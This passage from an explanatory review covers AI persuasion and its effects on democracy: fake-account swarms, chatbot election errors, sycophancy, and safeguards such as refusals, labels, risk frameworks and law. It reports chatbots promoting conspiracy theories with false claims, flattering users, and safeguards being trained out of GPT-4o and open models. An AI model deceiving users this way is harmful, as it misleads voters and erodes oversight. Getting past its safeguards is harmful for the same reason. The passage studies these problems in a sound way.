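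This is evidence that AI can make a view look popular, but weak evidence that people then adopt it. The posts came from GPT-3.5 and participants couldn't get replies, so a swarm that holds conversations might have a larger effect. Most participants also firmly rejected the claims to begin with, and repetition works best on claims people are unsure about.

Simulations have produced mixed evidence about coordinated AI accounts. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that such accounts could make it possible to engineer group opinion, and tests this with agents that argue against a simulated majority. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found no reliable advantage in spreading a message across many accounts over showing it to the audience equally often from one. Language models played the audience in both studies,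 so the results may not apply to people.

The main objection to the warning about swarms is that fake accounts still need an audience. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that 1% of users saw 70% of the posts from Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held such operations back. But Russia's operation was held back partly because few people followed its accounts, and cheaper posts don't solve that. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), there is still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

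The objection applies less to harassment, which Schroeder and colleagues also expect from swarms. A thousand accounts with no followers can still send abuse to one journalist. If the abuse makes her stop reporting on a subject, the public loses that reporting, even though almost nobody else saw the messages.

### The same arguments everywhere

Suppose a thousand residents ask the same model to help them object to a new airport. Each letter may be clearer than one the resident could have written alone. But if most letters lead with noise and house prices, the planning committee may never hear about the wetland that a few residents would otherwise have mentioned. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically and suggests that models adapted to individual writers could preserve some variety.

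AI can also change how groups settle on shared language. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, a computer paired participants at random, then showed partners each other's descriptions and a score for how similar they were. The table shows how similar the group's descriptions were at the end.

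| Share of AI agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

A few AI agents helped people in a group agree on descriptions, but a moderate number made agreement harder. When agents were a large majority, the group agreed again, but on the kind of description the agents used. Groups with few agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those with 75% agents listed triangles and squares. The agents all ran on the same model, so they started with similar descriptions, and they changed them less than people did. When agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61% of the words in the final descriptions.

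A weaker model had much less influence, so the result depends on how capable the agents are as well as how many there are. People also have no stake in how to describe a shape, so they would probably give up their own words for it more easily than their reasons for opposing a war.

*Argument Collapse* (2026) contends that language models make long-form public debate less varied. The best evidence against this comes from a researcher who had earlier reported finding such an effect. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) retracts the claim that language models had narrowed conservative speech more than progressive speech, because the original measure was affected by comment length. A better measure, applied to six million comments from two forums, showed no such narrowing and no special change when ChatGPT appeared. The two political camps had come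 to write more alike, but before ChatGPT's release.

Experiments have shown that AI can make language more uniform, but one large test found no sign of this in political discussion. The effect may exist elsewhere or be too small for the test's method to detect. Designers can also build a model to do the opposite, like the bot that added missing arguments to discussions of AI in healthcare.

### Doubting what is true

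If convincing fakes become common, people may stop believing genuine evidence. Suppose a recording seems to show a minister taking a bribe. A viewer who can't tell real recordings from fakes should be 99% confident that this one is real if 1 in 100 such recordings is fake, but only 50% confident if half are. Even a genuine recording is then weak evidence, and a guilty minister can simply call it a fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

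Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some propagandists may welcome exposure, because news of a fake campaign makes people doubt genuine ones. Opponents could discredit a real critic by calling her a bot. People who no longer trust strangers online might retreat into private groups, or rely on follower counts and verification badges to decide whom to believe. Politicians and celebrities would then gain attention, while a nurse with 40 followers would struggle more to convince anyone about conditions in her hospital.

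Misinformation in general seems to reduce trust in news and institutions. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found this link, but that research doesn't show how much AI adds to the effect or how often people reject true evidence as a result.

Distrust could also have a benefit, since people who trust anonymous posts less may turn to professional journalism and other accountable sources, as Schroeder and colleagues note. Participants in the 2026 contest could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information, so some extra caution would be sensible. But caution helps only if people doubt false claims more than true ones. People don't yet seem to distrust AI strongly, since labelling a message as AI-written has not made it less persuasive. A general collapse of trust caused by persuasive AI is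 still only a prediction.

### Asking a chatbot about politics

People who ask a chatbot about an election are already paying attention to it, and its answers often contain factual errors. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI counted 90% of the election answers as failures, but an answer could fail for bias or poor sourcing even if all its facts were right.

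Other tests found similar problems. In *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, Wilkins (2026) reports on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides, in which chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48% of the time. States United's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI. Accuracy had improved, but the answers directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time. Mistakes about how to vote can do harm without persuading anyone, because a person given the wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote.

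Chatbots also repeat other people's slant. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT, in 35% of their answers to Forum AI's foreign policy questions. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI developers will include the articles in training data.

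This strategy seems to have had limited success with chatbots so far. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though some of the AI summaries above search results warranted more caution. This fits with Forum AI's result, because a chatbot can cite a state outlet without repeating its false stories.

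Some people ask AI for voting advice as well as facts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter who asked Claude how to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the final round of a mayoral election. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Two candidates would advance, so the most useful vote was for whichever of the two women was competing more closely with Pratt. Bass and Raman both advanced, so the advice did her no harm, but she had relied on the model's judgement of the race.

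A chatbot might also change someone's politics without being instructed to. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies in which conversations with general-purpose chatbots shifted people's political views, including one by Yousefi and Madsen on chatbots without a persuasive prompt. A company could therefore cause these shifts without intending to, and a search for persuasive instructions would find nothing.

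Chatbots have made errors when answering political questions, and experiments suggest that their ordinary answers can influence people. But the accuracy tests don't measure how many voters believed the errors or what those voters would otherwise have read.

### What would people have done instead?

A chatbot that gets a third of its election answers partly wrong could still improve on the source it replaces. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the effect of using a chatbot always depends on what people would do instead. Medical researchers likewise usually compare a new drug with the existing treatment, which patients would otherwise receive. The table summarises the studies Tappin cites on the accuracy of people's beliefs.

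| What the chatbot replaces | How people did with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| No information | Better |
| Their own internet search | About the same |
| Material written by experts | Better or equal in some cases, worse in others |
| Fact-checks designed by researchers | Worse |

Most of these studies used older versions of ChatGPT, and the last comparison used GPT-3.5. Newer models may do better, partly because they can search the web.

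How alarming a chatbot's flattery seems also depends on what it is compared with. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot made people surer they were right, but they compared it only with a less agreeable chatbot. In one experiment, they had told the less agreeable chatbot to regard the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without a chatbot, most people would take such a problem to a friend or partner, who might flatter them just as much.

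The effect of persuasive AI depends on what it replaces, which is often another persuader. The expert contest suggests that a campaign adds about 6 points per conversation if it replaces canvassers with AI, and about 13 if it uses AI to reach people nobody would have contacted. Tappin points out that political advertisements are full of spin and selective facts, so a chatbot could mislead people and still be more accurate than the advertisement it replaced.

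This argument shows that most experiments don't measure chatbots' total effect on society, but chatbots could still be harmful. To estimate the total effect, researchers would need to know what people give up when they use a chatbot, for instance from time-use diaries or from experiments that ask some people to stop using one.

AI's effect on public debate may be worse in the long run than in a single conversation. Tappin mentions evidence that people click through to source websites less often when they see an AI summary. A reader may learn as much from the summary as from the article, but if the newspaper loses the income from her visit, it may eventually employ fewer reporters, leaving chatbots with less reporting to draw on.

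### Who would gain influence?

If AI can outperform expert persuaders, those with the best systems could gain influence. Hackenburg and colleagues expect them to be organisations that are already powerful, such as large companies, campaigns and governments. These organisations could replace their professional persuaders with AI, and might defeat opponents who have better arguments but weaker models.

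Equal access wouldn't entirely solve this, because the companies that build the models decide what they will argue for. Suppose groups for and against a new tax on data centres both use the same chatbot. If its developer has trained it to refuse to argue for the tax, only the opponents get help. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, every chatbot agreed to argue for its assigned position. But GPT-5.2 often refused to promote conspiracy theories, which shows that developers can make a model refuse to argue one side. Those refusals protected people, but a company could use the same power in its own interest.

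Companies also have commercial reasons to influence their users. Salvi and colleagues studied sponsored books because advertisers have a growing incentive to pay for a place in chatbots' answers. A company that can promote a sponsored novel could promote a policy in a similar way, though the eight-week experiment on basic income suggests that subtle political promotion is much less effective.

AI could also spread influence more widely by making advocacy cheaper. A tenants' group with two volunteers could use a chatbot to answer a thousand worried residents, far more than the volunteers could answer themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that small charities and grassroots activists could use AI to compete with better-funded rivals. Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, likewise expect some of the largest political effects where AI removes limits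 on what actors with few resources can produce. Those actors could include small teams of propagandists as well as tenants' groups.

How much this would help small groups compete depends on what holds them back. AI makes it easier to write and answer messages, but advertising space and voter lists still cost money. If the tenants' group and a property developer have equally good chatbots, the developer can still pay to reach many more residents. AI should therefore help small groups most where they already have an audience, such as their own members or a local forum.

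Nyhan and colleagues are more worried about governments. A state that controls the development of AI can build its preferred version of events into the models its citizens use. Those citizens may have few other sources to check the answers against, so neither competition between chatbots nor a critical press would limit the effect.

### Do small effects add up or cancel out?

Nyhan and colleagues think that fears about AI's effect on public opinion will probably prove exaggerated. They expect AI mostly to reinforce existing habits, with most people still reading little political news, and they expect large, lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to produce. This is a forecast rather than an experimental result, but it fits what happened when Velez and colleagues spent eight weeks covertly trying to change users' views.

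Fears about political persuasion have also been exaggerated before. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* discusses the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used personal data to target political messages in 2016. Many people credited it with swaying major votes, while critics dismissed its claims as marketing hype.

A small average effect can decide a close election if it pushes everyone toward the same candidate. Suppose 10 million people vote and 2 million of them regularly ask the same chatbot about politics. If it leads 1 in 100 of those users to switch from one candidate to the other, 20,000 people change their votes and the margin shifts by 40,000. Nobody would notice this in their own conversations, and an experiment with a few thousand people could easily miss it.

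If users are divided between chatbots that lean in different directions, the effects partly cancel. If 1.5 million people use one that favours the first candidate and 500,000 use one that favours the second, 15,000 votes move one way and 5,000 the other, shifting the margin by 20,000. A similar imbalance may already exist, since Forum AI found that the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and those from Grok mostly leaned right. But a biased answer doesn't necessarily change anyone's vote, so we can't calculate a real effect from these results.

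Another reason to expect smaller effects outside experiments is that deliberate campaigns often have opponents. A participant in an experiment usually hears from one chatbot with one goal, while a voter in a contested election may hear from both sides. If both sides use equally persuasive systems and reach the same people, one side's 10-point push could offset the other's.

This protection is weakest where only one side campaigns. A company that would lose millions under a new packaging rule has good reason to pay for persuasion, while shoppers who would each save a few pence have little reason to campaign for the rule. The protection may also be weaker when both sides campaign but one reaches more people or has a better model.

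Even when opposing campaigns leave the vote unchanged, they may still change how much voters know. A voter who hears false claims about both candidates can support the same one as before but know less about each. She might instead learn from each campaign what the other left out, as people do in a good debate, but only if enough of what the campaigns tell her is true.

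## Which safeguards reduce the risk?

The best-tested safeguard is to require a model to make only true claims, which makes its arguments for conspiracy theories much less persuasive but barely affects its arguments against them. Labeling arguments as AI-written has made much less difference. None of the safeguards that companies and governments now rely on would reliably stop a chatbot from persuading people with accurate but one-sided facts, and it isn't clear that safeguards should prevent this.

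### What models refuse to argue

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced how much it persuaded people of conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds. Costello and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, because anyone who writes a chatbot's instructions can leave that one out. Developers have to build the protection into the model for it to hold. GPT-5.2 already shows some of this protection. When the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false.

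Ordinary political persuasion differs from persuasion about conspiracy theories. The table compares the conspiracy experiments with the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which chatbots argued about college tuition for immigrants and the minimum wage.

| Model | What it had to argue for | How often it did so |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | A conspiracy theory | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | A conspiracy theory | 88% |
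| Grok 4 | A conspiracy theory | 94% |
| GPT-4o | A conspiracy theory | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A conspiracy theory | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 | A political position | 100% |

In their second experiment, with newer models, Chen and colleagues found that the models argued for a political position in every conversation except one, in which Claude discussed both sides. They tested GPT-5 but not GPT-5.2, so we don't know whether GPT-5.2 would also have argued for a political position.

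Developers have good reasons to treat the two tasks differently. Nearly all of the conspiracy theories were false, so a developer can block arguments for them without taking sides in a legitimate dispute. A model that refused to argue for a higher minimum wage would also turn away a trade union writing to its members and a student preparing for a debate. It couldn't reliably tell the student from a political campaign, because a campaign can claim to be a student.

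Some developers have made their models less willing to argue for clearly harmful things. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of whether models will try to persuade someone of such things. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases. The paper reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 later almost never tried, while Gemini got worse. But the later Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories almost every time, so a model that is cautious about obvious harm may still promote falsehoods.

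Developers can also train models not to use manipulative tactics such as guilt or false urgency. This would protect people from pressure, but it might not make the models less persuasive, because Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent link between such tactics and whether people changed their minds.

### When the developer loses control

Someone who downloads an open model can write its instructions, train it to stop refusing and run it where the developer can't see the conversations. The developer can't take the copy back. This is already a practical problem, because Hackenburg and colleagues have made an open model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o.

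Closed models are easier to protect than open ones, but their safeguards can still be removed. Costello and colleagues produced a version of GPT-4o, a closed model, with almost no safeguards by training it further. A company that sells this kind of training can at least inspect the data its customers use and close their accounts.

Models with weak safeguards could also lead companies to relax their own rules. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers what other public models can do when it decides whether to release a risky one. It reasons that its own release adds little risk if an equally capable rival model has few safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to keep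 its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four dangers it would track as its models improved. The others were cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and models acting autonomously. It dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025 and now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

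The company did not say in its announcement which criterion persuasion failed to meet. Persuasion is measurable, as dozens of experiments show. It is harder to call it new, since propaganda is ancient. The effects of a conversation mostly fade, but a covert campaign can have a lasting effect on an election, because voters may find out about it only after the winner has taken office.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a "research category", its label for possible severe risks that do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or as something to handle through its usage rules.

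Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's formal risk documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and Californian requirements, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with election interference as an example. It describes three levels of increasing danger for each of the other risks but sets none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release is often a better safeguard than testing before it.

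Monitoring has some value because the harm from an influence operation depends on how many people it reaches, which no test can show in advance. But a company can't use monitoring to find out before release that a new model is unusually persuasive. Outsiders learned how persuasive the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was only from an experiment run after its release. Chen and colleagues compared four models in a study with 6,157 participants, so a large company could afford a similar test before each major release.

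Written rules are weaker evidence of safety than tests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave, but OpenAI acknowledges in it that the models people use do not yet fully follow it. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the document prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. GPT-5 nevertheless produced arguments for every political position Chen and colleagues gave it. This broke the rule only if one-sided argument counts as manipulation.

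OpenAI also publishes a "system card" with test results for each major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model handled teenagers' emotional reliance on it better than its predecessor did. This is relevant because some companion apps pressure users who try to leave. However, the test scores the model's replies, not their effect on teenagers.

### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

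Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction that September, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the new category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. The framework works roughly as follows:

1. Before the first public release of a new leading model, the company tests its dangerous capabilities.
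2. It compares the results with an alert threshold, designed to give warning before a model reaches the "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards.
3. If a model reaches the alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response.
4. If a model reaches the critical level, the company releases it publicly only after deciding that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

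Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the model was more effective at manipulation than material that did not come from generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it stayed below the alert threshold. Yet the same model readily used false claims to promote conspiracy theories, so a model can pass a test for severe harm and still mislead people.

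In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels to catch significant risks that fall short of the critical level. It set them for weapons, AI research and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend), but not for manipulation. A month earlier, Google DeepMind (2026) had described the critical level for manipulation as exploratory. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. That reliance matters particularly for manipulation because researchers have not agreed on the point at which persuasion becomes dangerous.

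Anthropic took a third approach. It left persuasion out of the commitments in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. In September 2025, it relaxed its usage rules to allow more political writing but still forbade deception and voter targeting. Anthropic has to catch violations, such as a campaign lying to voters, and enforce these rules itself, because Claude usually does what a persuader asks.

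### Labels

A label tells people that AI produced what they are reading or seeing. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

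Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The label might have reduced the effect by up to about a sixth, but a large reduction is unlikely. People noticed the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it.

Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and chose little-discussed policies. They also called the AI an "expert", which may have increased its credibility. A label without that word, or one on a message about a more divisive subject, might reduce persuasion more. Older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, so the average result may not apply to everyone.

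Other evidence is less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Gallegos and colleagues. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites research in which an AI label weakened helpful messages, in this case corrections of health misinformation, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss.

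Labels work better on fake images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. The table shows, in standard deviations, how three labels changed people's responses in the first of two experiments.

| Label | Belief in the post's claim | Willingness to share it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | −0.14 | No clear change |
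| "Manipulated" | −0.27 | Lower |
| "False" | −0.23 | Lower |

A photograph of an arrest is evidence only if a camera recorded the arrest, so learning that AI made it removes most of its value. But an argument for paying college athletes gives the same reasons whether a person or AI wrote it. A label on a political message could still help readers by naming the group that paid for it, because they would know whose interests the message served.

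### Fake accounts and warnings

Account verification could stop one operator from using many accounts to fake public agreement. If a platform checks that each account belongs to a different person, the operator has to pay real people to post. Verification also creates a risk for people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting fraud at work. A platform could reduce that risk by confirming that users are real people without publishing their names.

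Platforms can also search for AI-written text, but detection software missed most of the paraphrased propaganda in the experiment by Dash and colleagues. It may be easier to catch coordinated behaviour, such as accounts that always reply to the same people within minutes of each other.

Teaching the public to distrust chatbots might protect people from false theories, but it might also make it harder for chatbots to talk them out of such theories. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether the chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Frequent users of AI were more resistant, which suggests that experience helps, but these are correlations and frequent users differ from other people in many ways.

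Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books suggests that general warnings may also do little to change behaviour. Specific corrections look more promising. They reversed the effect of chatbots that had promoted a conspiracy theory and did not undo the good effect of chatbots that had argued against one. But most conversations with chatbots are private, so nobody outside them knows what to correct.

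### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate or deceive people, or exploit their vulnerabilities, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a chatbot that frightened a patient into giving up her medicine, but probably not one that gave a voter 25 accurate reasons to support a tax on flights and none to oppose it. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, which a test of significant harm could miss.

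The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation and keep it acceptable. The legal duties behind the code took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission can fine these developers under the AI Act from August 2026. The code leaves companies a lot of freedom. OpenAI's document, for example, lists harmful manipulation as a risk but sets no levels for it. A small open model trained to persuade would probably fall outside the code.

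The United States has no general federal law on AI in election messages, though several narrower rules cover part of the problem. Two bills from 2023 that would have required labels, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, lapsed. In 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI and said that its ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates already applied.

| Rule | What it covers | What it would miss |
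|---|---|---|
| Federal ruling on robocalls, 2024 | Calls with AI-generated voices, which generally need the recipient's consent | Written conversations |
| California's bot law, in force since 2019 | Bots that pose as people to influence a vote or a sale | Bots that admit what they are |
| California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 | Disclosure of AI-generated images, video and audio | Written arguments |

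Many states also restrict deceptive AI-generated images or recordings of candidates. These laws deal with fabricated evidence, whereas the chatbots in the persuasion experiments changed minds mainly through written arguments. California's law on frontier models concerns catastrophes. OpenAI's document for that law gives the examples of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A persuasion campaign would be unlikely to do either.

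### The free-speech objection

Persuading voters is a normal part of democracy, and nobody expects a campaigner to present the other side's case. A government with the power to ban arguments for being too persuasive could use it against its critics. Even rules against deception can go too far, because officials or courts have to decide what is deceptive, and satire often looks like a lie. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content for violating the right to free speech.

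Supporters of regulation can reply that a law doesn't have to judge arguments. Chen and colleagues accept that persuasion is legitimate and see the danger in particular conditions, such as foreign interference, the manipulation of vulnerable people and large-scale misinformation. Rules against secret foreign funding or fake identities would apply equally to every opinion. They are easier to defend than limits on content, but they would not restrict a highly persuasive chatbot that is run openly.

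Opponents and journalists can watch a television advertisement and respond to it, but they can't see what a chatbot told a million voters in private conversations. A law could require campaigns to publish the instructions they give their chatbots, along with anonymized samples of the conversations. This would show opponents what they need to answer without restricting what campaigns can argue.
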